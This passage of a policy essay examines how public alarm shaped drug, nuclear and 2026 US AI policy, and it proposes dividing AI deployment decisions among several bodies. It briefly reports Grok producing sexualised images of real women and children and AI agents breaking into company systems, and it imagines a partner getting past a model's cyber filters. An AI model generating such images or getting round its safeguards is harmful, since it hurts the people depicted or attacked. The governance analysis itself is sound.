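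An agency can hardly write a new procedure in a few days, so the protest may have had less effect than it seems. Vice-President George Bush, who led a task force on deregulation, had asked the FDA for one that August. The Los Angeles Times (1989) judged that the activists had accelerated a trend under way since Frank Young became commissioner in 1984. Former commissioner David Kessler later seemed to suggest that the FDA would have approved the new medicines in due time anyway. According to POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, the activist Peter Staley objected that this account left out the activists and ignored the parallel track.

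The case therefore fails the first condition, because the FDA was already moving in the direction the activists wanted. It also involved a small, very determined group more than a shift in national opinion. Staley is probably right that the activists affected the timing and design of the changes, even if some faster route would have come without them.

The FDA approved the first protease inhibitors, a much more effective kind of HIV drug, through accelerated approval in 1995 and 1996. US deaths from HIV then fell from about 31,000 in 1996 to about 16,500 in 1997. Nobody knows how many months the activists saved, but if the new drugs caused the whole fall, each month of delay would have meant roughly 1,200 more deaths.

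Early access also had drawbacks. Concorde, a large European trial, reported in 1993 that AZT raised immune cell counts in people without symptoms but did not help them live longer, so cell counts could be a misleading measure of benefit. Treatment Action Group's *Access Versus Answers*, a critique by activists themselves, argues that a much larger trial of another drug, ddI, would have made the parallel track unnecessary and produced an answer in six months instead of three years. ACT UP veterans wrote in The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP* that they had quickly realised access alone would not save them. They studied trial design with biostatisticians and pressed for better evidence as well as faster approval.

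### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating drug prices in 1959 and in 1961 introduced a bill that would, among other things, have given the FDA more control over drug trials. The drug industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some of Kefauver's fellow Democrats opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first, according to an FDA interview with the agency's historian John Swann. In June 1962 a Senate committee weakened the bill.

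By July 1962, the evidence that thalidomide caused birth defects was several months old. Its German maker had withdrawn the drug in November 1961, and the company seeking to sell it in America had withdrawn its application in March. But few Americans had heard of it. That July, Kefauver alerted the press to revive his bill, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Newspapers told the story of Frances Kelsey, and the public learned that the company that had applied to sell the drug in America had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for supposed trials. About 20,000 patients took them, including at least 207 pregnant women.

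Kefauver acted as an availability entrepreneur, though in this case the danger was real. Congress passed a stronger bill unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, according to the FDA. The law required companies to prove that their drugs were effective and to report serious side effects once a drug was on sale.

This case nearly passes the test. Congress and the White House had not promised to keep the old law, but they had resisted changing it. The order of events is better evidence than their statements. Officials had known about the birth defects for months while the bill stalled, and it moved only after the public found out and their alarm forced Congress to act.

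Critics doubt that the 1962 law addressed the danger that had frightened people. The Cato Institute quotes two drug researchers who believed that thalidomide would have reached the US market even under the new rules, because the required animal tests would probably have missed the birth defects. This is a fair criticism of the rule on effectiveness, since thalidomide did work as a sedative. It is less fair to the law as a whole, which also tightened the rules for trials. Thalidomide had reached so many Americans without approval through loosely controlled trials, and seventeen American babies were born with deformities tied to the drug.

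The later estimates are mixed. Peltzman's 1973 study estimated that the law's net effect was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases, because patients lost far more from missing good new drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones. *Peltzman Revisited*, which updates the analysis, found that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. But the FDA found that many of the older drugs it reviewed were ineffective, so the rule on effectiveness did address a real problem. Neither calculation includes the value of being able to trust that a medicine works.

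The alarm also determined which reforms passed. Kefauver had started with drug prices, but the Senate defeated the provision meant to lower them (reported at the time under the headline *SENATE APPROVES DRUG SAFETY BILL; VOTE UNANIMOUS*). Congress had also been considering rules for medical devices, but it set them aside to deal with drugs and did not pass them until 1976, according to MD+DI's *The Tragedy That Stalled Medical Device Regulation* (2023). Before then, the Dalkon Shield, an unsafe contraceptive device, injured thousands of women.

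### Correcting officials or misleading them

Kuran and Sunstein want to protect officials from this kind of pressure by better insulating civil servants, subjecting agencies' claims about risk to peer review, and creating a public website where people could check scientific information. They think a government should not spend billions on a minor danger just because everybody is talking about it. But like Dahl, they reject rule by experts, and they accept that people who know the facts may reasonably fear some deaths more than others.

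In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a reply to Sunstein's later work, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argue that disputes about risk are partly disputes about how people should live. A German who opposes nuclear power may also be objecting to a society that depends on huge plants and a few specialists. On this view, an expert who dismisses the fear as a miscalculation misses part of the disagreement. Kahan and colleagues concede that the best defence of Sunstein's approach may be that it keeps such conflicts, which can be bitter, out of the law. They would prefer procedures that are both rational and respectful of different worldviews, but admit that these are hard to design.

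Of the four cases, thalidomide best supports the view that public pressure corrects complacent officials. AIDS also supports it, because patients could see the harm from delay more clearly than the FDA. Germany is the best case for the view that pressure distorts policy. Voters were entitled to refuse even a small risk of a nuclear disaster, as a narrow majority of Austrians had done at Zwentendorf, but coal, the alternative, was dangerous too. People who die from coal pollution rarely know what killed them, so nobody marched on their behalf. A poll that gave the expected deaths from both coal and nuclear power would have been better evidence of what Germans wanted than a poll only about closing reactors.

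## How public alarm and enthusiasm have moved governments on AI

Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI before the Trump administration showed any interest in it. Navigator Research put the share at 60 per cent in December 2025 and 66 per cent in October 2026. Navigator also asked people to choose the top five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose much more over the same period, from 7 per cent in December to 11 per cent in August, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in early October.

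AI grew more than any other issue in the survey in 2026. By October it was level with crime and taxes, but far behind inflation (61 per cent), jobs and the economy (44) and healthcare (41). The measure counts people who rank AI fifth the same as people who rank it first, so it shows how many want action but not how many would change their vote to get it.

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked instead whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of the 2,140 adults surveyed between 24 and 28 September said too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent said too slowly. A truck driver afraid of losing work and a hospital manager afraid of hackers could both answer "too fast", so the result doesn't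 show what people want done about any particular model. This is also a single poll, so Navigator's series is the better guide to how opinion changed.

| When | What happened | Share with AI in their top five |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | | 7% |
| 7 April 2026 | Officials warn bank chiefs about Mythos | |
| 21 May | Trump cancels the signing of an AI order | |
| 2 June | Trump signs a narrower order | |
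| 12 June | Commerce restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | |
| August | | 11% |
| September | Laboratory heads call for a slower pace and Trump refuses; six companies sign the White House Accord on the 29th | 16% |
| Early October | | 21% |
| 3 November | Midterm elections | |

Navigator's report gives no figure for the months between December and August, so concern could have jumped in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But ten points of the fourteen-point rise came after August, and the administration had already made its main decisions about releases by then.

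### Alarm among officials

On 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to the Treasury to warn them about Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him as saying that the bankers were already in town, which makes the summons sound slightly less urgent. But two of the government's most senior economic officials treated one model as a risk to the banks at a time when few voters ranked AI among their priorities.

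Until then, the administration had been moving the other way. Three days after revoking President Biden's order on AI, Trump issued an order that effectively ended safety testing requirements. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change of direction to Mythos, and reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120. In early May, national security officials feared a major cyberattack using AI, while economic and technology officials feared complicating deployments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

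Public opinion did not cause this change, by the test that Germany's nuclear reversal probably passed. The administration had committed itself to a contrary policy, which meets the first condition. But there is no sign of a large shift in opinion beforehand, and Mythos was new technical evidence that could justify the change without such a shift. Officials were almost certainly alarmed before the public was.

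Voters may have influenced officials less directly. Some in the administration reportedly worried about the political repercussions if a devastating AI-enabled attack happened. That would be a case of what Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson call "rational anticipation".

### The cancelled signing

By the third week of May, the White House had an order ready under which developers could voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. On 21 May, with some executives already travelling to Washington for the ceremony, Trump called it off.

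Trump told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody," and that he had backed off the AI executive order because it might get in the way of that lead. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that he had spoken to David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, adds that Sacks, who had left as AI adviser in March, had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated no objection. Sacks then told Trump that voluntary vetting could turn into de facto licensing, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. According to Semafor, the order's opponents also found allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff.

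This is the best-documented link between outside pressure and a government decision on AI in 2026. The calls came hours before the cancellation, and an official quoted by Lawfare said Sacks had "derailed" the order. How much persuasion Trump needed is less clear. One of Axios' sources said he "just hates regulation", in which case the callers may only have encouraged a decision he was already inclined to make.

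The industry was also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary system, while Musk and Zuckerberg were building their own advanced models.

Trump's own supporters probably disagreed with him. That week Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists asked him in an open letter to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, 79 per cent wanted the government to test models before release, and 87 per cent wanted it to have the power to block any that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, and it published the poll a day after the cancellation, too late to affect it. Even if the figures are roughly right, Trump risked little by ignoring them, because few voters choose a candidate based on a postponed order on voluntary testing.

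Twelve days later, Trump signed a narrower order that allowed up to 30 days for the review. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats even this version as a sharp change from the administration's earlier position. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the people who want AI developed as fast as possible were still in charge.

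Both descriptions are fair. The administration went from dismantling safety tests to asking for them, but it also addressed much of the industry's objection by shortening the review and stating that it was not imposing a licensing requirement.

It is unclear what changed Trump's mind in those twelve days, but the most likely influence came from inside the government. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent had been privately alarmed at the slow pace of AI policy even before the cancellation. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, does not usually deal with AI but was receptive to Bessent's concerns about Mythos and the financial sector, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Under the order, Bessent's department would lead the new clearinghouse for software flaws, and Wiles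 would help designate the models to be reviewed. Wiles, a veteran political strategist, may also have been thinking about the midterms, though the reported concern was about banks.

### The September calls to slow down

In September, warnings about AI came from people who had more to lose by giving them. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that AI could cause human extinction. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and leaders at Google supported a coordinated slowdown (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). When chief executives say their own industry is moving too fast, people who know little about AI have some reason to believe them.

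Navigator's figure rose by five points between August and September and by five more by early October, which fits the idea that these warnings alarmed the public. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, argued at a post-election event that executives' talk of job losses and other risks had reinforced people's anxieties. But voters were also hearing about AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems, and midterm candidates were talking about data centres. Navigator did not ask why people had become more concerned. The warnings could plausibly have caused the rise, but the evidence so far shows only that the rise came after them.

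The warnings did not persuade President Trump. By 15 September he had rejected a slowdown because the United States might lose its lead over China, and some of his allies dismissed the laboratory heads' concerns as overblown or self-serving. At the start of October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had also turned down cooperation with China, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping.

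The two refusals are hard to reconcile. If the United States can't slow down because China would overtake it, an agreement for both to slow down is the obvious remedy. Trump may doubt that China would keep such an agreement, or that anyone could check. Or he may mainly want the United States to win, in which case evidence about safety would not change his decision much.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

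The administration responded to the September warnings with a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

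The agreement is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company could ignore its auditors, breaking a promise to the president, and still release its model, so the Accord leaves the final decision with the developer. It refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). The signatories and the administration disagreed about how much the Accord had settled. Amodei said it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump.

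Some direct evidence suggests that the signatories had the public in mind. At the White House, Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. The timing also fits, since the pact came five weeks before an election and after a month of bad news about AI. But Trump refused to slow development both before and after the pact, so public opinion cannot have forced a change of policy and at most affected how the administration presented its existing one.

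According to Wlezien's thermostatic model, the Accord should have reduced demand for action, but Navigator's figure was higher in early October than in September. The October survey came only days after the signing, though, and some respondents had probably not heard of the Accord.

The administration considered going further. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order to create an industry-run body that would regulate developers of the most advanced models, similar to one Demis Hassabis had proposed. Officials circulated the draft internally, but it stalled.

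### China, investors and attached users

Enthusiasm for AI has moved governments at least as much as alarm has, but most of it has not come from the general public. Trump gave competition with China as the reason for cancelling the May order and for refusing to slow down in September. Yet in the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to compete with China on AI, while about eight in ten said the same about keeping AI under human control. Fortune reported that 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's performance on AI. Republicans care more than Democrats about competing with other countries, so Trump may have been following part of his party's base, though not the public as a whole.

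Investment probably affects policy mainly by giving a few people access to the president, and the calls before the cancelled signing are well documented. So much money is at stake in AI companies that a government restricting them also risks a fall in the stock market, which many voters would notice. On the day of the Accord, Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. But nobody has shown that the risk of a market fall decided a particular case.

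Ordinary users are another source of enthusiasm. Frequent users told Navigator they were more hopeful than anxious about AI, by 40 per cent to 26, but 62 per cent of them still wanted more regulation.

Users can evidently make a company reconsider withdrawing a model they rely on, at least for a while. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Some users said they had lost a friend, and within about a day the company agreed to give paying subscribers the old model back. OpenAI retired it again in February 2026, despite more protests.

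There is much less evidence that users changed the government's mind about Fable 5. One business customer sued over the June order and four members of Congress questioned it, but the Commerce Department lifted it after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and promised to cooperate. There is little evidence of wider protest by users, and Anthropic had strong reason to negotiate hard without pressure from them.

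### Grok outside the United States

Some governments have responded to public anger about AI within days. Around the new year of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real women so that the women appeared almost naked. Grok did so on a large scale, and some of the pictures showed children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia a day later. On 14 January X said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people in this way. Both countries later restored access.

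In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised the same day to bring into force a law against creating such images. Parliament had passed that law in June 2025, and ministers had announced in December that they would ban "nudification" tools. The anger therefore sped up a policy the government already had, just as AIDS activists probably sped up one the FDA already had.

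Indonesia and Malaysia are better examples of alarm causing a decision about deployment, because both cut off a working product. But the pictures themselves were enough reason to act, so officials might have done the same without an outcry. The harm was also unusually easy to see. Anyone could understand what was wrong with the pictures, whereas most people would need an expert to tell them whether a model can hack into a bank.

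### The midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) says that anger over data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI, helped them win, and that political groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. The polls only partly support this claim.

Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a major factor. These results are compatible because a voter can have several major factors in mind and still vote mainly on grocery prices. About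 four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

Data centres could have helped the Democrats win only by changing some people's votes or leading some people to turn out. CBS News found that most opponents of data centres voted Democratic, but this could be because Democrats were already more likely to oppose them. Most Republicans also opposed having a new one nearby, and they still mostly voted Republican. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the result, describing most voters as exhausted and exasperated by Trump.

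Ohio offers the best evidence that opposition to data centres affected an election. The Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his Senate campaign, called the Republican incumbent Jon Husted "the face of data centers", and won. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a poll from the month before the election in which 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building more. But Brown was also running in a good year for Democrats. Comparing his result with those of Democrats in similar states who said little about data centres would give better evidence of an effect than his victory alone.

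Politicians may have changed their positions even if few voters changed theirs. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic campaigns, noted that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Mamo interpreted the shifts as a response to public resistance but had not seen either governor's private polling. That governors from opposing parties moved the same way before a vote is consistent with both anticipating voters' reactions, though higher electricity demand might also have worried them.

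### Data centres as an outlet for unease

On the same day, towns and counties held 41 votes affecting data centres, and opponents of development won 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, counts 27 approved measures, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and 13 rejected proposals that would have helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

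The places that voted on these measures are not a fair sample of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where people are already angry about a project. However, the CBS exit polls found that large majorities nationally opposed having a data centre in their own community. Persily saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted on the measures.

Some people oppose data centres because they worry about electricity bills, water, noise and land, and concern about AI's environmental effects had grown over the previous year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Persily warned against calling these objections irrational but thought that broader anxiety about AI also influenced them. In Buchanan's focus groups, people described data centres as "soulless" places where "nobody actually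 works", and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Mamo heard from voters who felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, though they were not angry about any specific thing AI was doing.

A local ballot is one of the few places where people with that feeling can vote on anything to do with AI. People in Piqua could ban data centres, though nobody in Ohio could vote on whether OpenAI should release GPT-6 Astra. These ballots therefore attract discontent that has little to do with water or noise. The results are more than planning decisions, but they don't show whether voters support frontier models, which the ballots did not mention. Mamo, who thinks some areas need the economic development, was wary of treating the opposition as a national mandate.

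The votes changed what companies can build in those places but had no comparable effect on the federal government, at least before the election. Trump backed more data centres on the day of the Accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), although polls already showed how unpopular data centres were.

Local bans on data centres also do little about the risks that worry people most. When Navigator asked people for their top two concerns about AI, 44 per cent chose safety and security, which covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity. If enough towns refused data centres, developers might run short of computing power and release fewer models. Otherwise, a developer can build in the next county or another country, and a town's refusal does not reduce its exposure to the finished model.

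## Arrangements that divide the decision

A body that is good at one of the four powers over a deployment is often bad at another. The Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline within hours, but officials never published their evidence. Parliament settled mitochondrial donation in public, but this came seven years after it first legislated for the procedure. Many proposals therefore have one body set the standard and another apply it to each model, and let others stop a model in an emergency or overturn a decision.

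Dividing the powers also makes them harder to abuse. A president who wanted to punish a developer would have to act under a standard Congress had written and then defend the action before a judge.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six ways of governing AI on criteria that include whether the people affected can challenge decisions and whether the arrangement survives the failure of one part. The FDA's rules for medical devices that use AI got the top rating for accountability. The agency can recall a device, manufacturers report problems to a database, and advisory committees and Congress ask questions. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement, but they suggest that accountability usually requires several bodies.

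### One full arrangement

In a full division of the decision, the legislature would decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to require permission and how much risk is acceptable. A regulator would then decide whether to allow each model with those capabilities, and developers could release all other models without permission. The executive could stop a model for 14 days in an emergency, and a court could review the stop within that time.

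A citizens' assembly would advise the legislature whenever it set or changed the limit on risk. An assembly can take several months at that stage without delaying any particular model. Its members would judge how much danger they would accept in return for what benefits, and would not have to judge test results. The legislature would have to vote on their advice.

The arrangement also needs a default rule for each body.

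| Body | What it decides | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Which capabilities need permission, and how much risk is acceptable | The old standard stays in force |
| Citizens' assembly | What to advise on a new or changed standard | The legislature votes without its advice after a fixed date |
| Regulator | Whether a particular model meets the standard | The model stays unreleased, and the developer can ask a court to set a deadline |
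| Executive | Whether to stop a model in an emergency | The regulator's decision stands |
| Courts | Whether the regulator or the executive broke the law | The decision stands, but an emergency stop still expires |

In the United States, a regulator would have little independence from the executive because, since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss its heads. Its independence would depend mostly on published standards, written reasons for its decisions, and the courts.

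### The Center for American Progress's proposal

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to write part of such an arrangement into law. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to act against a model that threatens national security, and suggests a clear but temporary power to restrict such a model. Officials would have to disclose any restriction, the developer could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it.

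These conditions would apply whichever law officials relied on, and to open-weight models too. This breadth is the best part of the proposal, because if Congress attached the conditions only to a new AI statute, officials could avoid them by using export controls again.

The proposal does not specify how long a "temporary" restriction could last or how Congress would override it. If Congress had to pass an ordinary joint resolution, a president with the support of 34 senators could veto it and keep the restriction in place, so a short expiry date would probably protect developers better. The override would let Congress lift a restriction, but not impose one on a model that the executive had wrongly left unrestricted. For that, Congress would need the broader rules for frontier models that the think tank also requests.

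### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act contains a much more detailed version of the emergency power. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, likes how it divides the work: the law sets one public standard, competing verifiers apply it, and the government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves poor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as being before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

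Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, including internal use. The secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. This order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to produce the evidence and rule within 30 days of the request. To extend the suspension, the secretary would have to issue a 90-day final order with written findings.

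Congressional committees would get a copy of each order within three days but could not cancel it. The secretary would have to publish final orders, but not provisional ones. No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The June export controls lasted 18 days. If the secretary had issued them under this bill, they would have ended before any judge could ask whether the evidence was good enough. A right to a provisional ruling within a week would fix this.

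The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes the procedure as the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could avoid the procedure by giving a different reason. Secretary Lutnick's June letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and a future secretary might argue that this was an ordinary export matter. The Center for American Progress's wording would close this loophole.

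The bill also leaves verifiers the hardest question, which is how to weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. It defines acceptable precautions as those that make the benefits outweigh the risk, but two verifiers who agreed on every test result could still weigh them differently. In a fully divided arrangement, the legislature would have to decide how to weigh them.

### An invented case

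Suppose a developer has built a model called Kestrel. (This example is invented, including its figures and test results.) Forty partner companies already use Kestrel over the internet, and it is ready for public release on day 0. It can break into well-defended networks without human help, though filters block requests from ordinary users to do this.

One team of testers thinks Kestrel would barely help a novice make a dangerous virus, and another thinks it would help a lot. A study using harmless materials is comparing novices who have Kestrel with novices who have only a search engine, and its results are due on day 60. On day 3, a partner finds a way past the cyber filters, which the developer will need two weeks to fix.

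**Executive control.** Under a system like the American one of 2026, the developer could release Kestrel on day 0. If it volunteered for review, officials would have until day 30 to examine the model. Their classified benchmark covers only cyber skills, so they would probably clear Kestrel once the developer repaired the filters, a month before the results of the biological study. If the developer skipped the review, the commerce secretary could order a shutdown on day 3, based on the partner's evidence, and lift it around day 17. If nobody acted, Kestrel would stay public with a known flaw.

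**Legislative control.** If Kestrel needed an act of Congress, a bill that moved as fast as New Zealand's gun law would pass on day 26. Members would vote after hearing from two teams of experts who disagreed, and 34 days before the study that might settle the matter. If they waited for the study, the bill would have to compete with everything else before Congress. If Congress never acted, the public would never get Kestrel, even if the study found it harmless. Meanwhile, the partners would keep their access to the flawed model unless the law covered them too.

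**Regulatory control.** A regulator with licensing power would receive the developer's evidence on day 0, repeat the cyber tests, require the repair and wait for the study. It could rule by day 75. If it did nothing, Kestrel would stay off the market. Suppose the study found that Kestrel raised novices' success rate by somewhere between 2 and 9 percentage points. If the statute set no limit, the regulator would have to decide how large an increase to allow while the developer was impatient to release a finished product.

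Under divided control, the legislature has already set a limit of 5 percentage points, after hearing from a citizens' assembly, and decided what should happen when estimates fall on both sides of it. The regulator can then approve a release if the developer can withdraw it and filters divert biology questions to a weaker model. The regulator cannot approve the release of open weights.

- On day 0 the regulator starts its review, and the public has to wait.
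- On day 3 the executive suspends the partners' access for 14 days. It gives the developer and a court its reasons and the partner's demonstration of the flaw.
- On day 8 a judge hears the developer's objections. The demonstration works, so the judge leaves the stop in place.
- On day 17 the stop expires. The developer has repaired the filters, the regulator's testers can't get past them, and the partners regain access.
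- On day 75, with the study in hand, the regulator approves a public release over the internet and refuses permission for open weights. Sexton points out that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", so the regulator sets a date to look at Kestrel again.
- If the regulator has not ruled by day 90, Kestrel stays unreleased, but the developer can ask a court to set a deadline.

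Divided control is no faster than a regulator deciding alone, and 75 days is a long time when rivals release new models every few weeks. If the review and the study both began 60 days earlier, during internal use, the decision would come on about day 15. The main advantage of divided control is that elected members chose the limit before they knew which company it would affect.

The case favors the divided arrangement because the legislature happened to have set a limit for the danger that turned up. If Kestrel had been dangerous in an unforeseen way, the regulator would have had no standard to apply. The executive could have stopped the model for 14 days, but Congress would have been unlikely to write a new standard in that time. The law would therefore need a general clause that let the regulator hold back a model for a few months if it posed a serious new danger, while the legislature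 decided what to do.

### GM crops and blurred responsibility

When several bodies share a decision, each can blame the others for it. The EU has had this problem for years with genetically modified crops.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) first assesses the crop. If it finds no risk, the Commission proposes an authorisation and national officials vote on it in a committee, according to EUbusiness. Approving or rejecting the proposal takes a qualified majority of at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If there is no such majority either way, a higher-level appeal committee votes. If that vote is also inconclusive, the Commission decides.

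In practice the Commission nearly always decides. Governments had never reached a qualified majority for or against a GM authorisation, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2017)85* (2017). The appeal committee handled 40 cases on all subjects between 2011 and 2015, and 36 of them ended without a clear result.

Abstentions are part of the reason, because a country that abstains still counts towards the total. Suppose 12 of the 27 countries vote for a crop, seven vote against and eight abstain. The 12 are only 44 per cent of the total, so the vote fails even though supporters outnumber opponents. A minister who abstains can tell anti-GM voters that Brussels approved the crop, while importers still get their animal feed. Teffer, in *Brussels wants states to share flak for GMO approvals*, described governments as "hiding behind the commission". The European Commission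 has an excuse too. When it approved four crops in December 2025, it said in *Commission authorises and renews use of four safe genetically modified crops* (2025) that it had a "legal obligation to decide".

The same thing happened in 2026 with a maize called NK603 × T25, which companies may import into the EU but farmers may not grow there. Bayer applied in April 2024 to renew the import permission, and EFSA found no new hazards. National officials failed to reach a majority on 27 April 2026 and again on 2 June, and the Commission renewed the permission on 29 June. Nine days later, the European Parliament objected by 460 votes to 189, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 115(2) and (3)* (2026). In its resolution, *Genetically modified maize NK603 × T25* (2026), Parliament complained of a "persistent democratic deficit". It had passed nearly 100 similar resolutions since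 2014, but they do not bind the Commission.

The maize may well be safe, so this is better evidence of poor accountability than of bad decisions. The Commission's duty to decide is useful because it makes it harder for governments to halt approvals by doing nothing, as they did between 1999 and 2004, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will defend the decision.

In 2017 the Commission proposed to ignore abstentions when counting the majority and to publish each country's vote in the appeal committee. In the example, the 12 supporters would then be 63 per cent of the 19 countries voting, and would win if they also represented enough of the population. Governments and Parliament never agreed on the change. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement" (European Law Blog, *The Proposal to Reform Comitology is Dead. Long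 Live Comitology!*, 2025). It completed the withdrawal that October (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025). Governments that benefit from unclear responsibility have little reason to clarify it, so an AI law should include these voting and publication rules from the start.

Under the EU's procedure, national governments and the Commission both decide whether a crop should go on sale. A divided arrangement for AI should instead give each body a different question to decide. Each would have a dated record of its own decision. If someone used Kestrel to make a virus, investigators could then ask whether the legislature had set the limit too high, the regulator had missed something in the tests, or the executive had ignored a warning.

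The FRONTIER Act would make it harder to hold the verifier that assessed a model responsible. People harmed in a catastrophe could not sue the verifier unless they had "clear and convincing" evidence of wilful misconduct. The government could revoke its licence, but that would not compensate the victims. Some protection is reasonable, since few firms would assess frontier models if one honest mistake could bankrupt them. A cap on damages would protect them without removing nearly all liability.

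### Several vetoes

Each extra body that has to approve a release makes it more likely that a harmless model will be blocked. Suppose four bodies must all agree, and each wrongly rejects one harmless model in ten. If their mistakes are independent, about 34 per cent of harmless models will be rejected by at least one body (1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>).

The same four bodies would also catch more of the dangerous models than one body would. If each independently missed 30 per cent of them, all four together would miss fewer than 1 per cent (0.3<sup>4</sup>). In practice they would rely on much of the same test evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, so the extra vetoes would block fewer harmless models and catch fewer dangerous ones than if their errors were independent.

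The divided arrangement limits the problem by requiring only the regulator's approval. The executive can pause a release but not block it permanently, a court can overturn only an unlawful decision, and the legislature votes on standards. Deadlines for these bodies also matter, because a competitor that can't get a model banned may still benefit from persuading one of them to delay it.

### Emergency stops that never end

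An official who has stopped a dangerous model has little to gain from allowing it again. Few people will thank the official if nothing goes wrong, and everyone will know who approved the model if something does.

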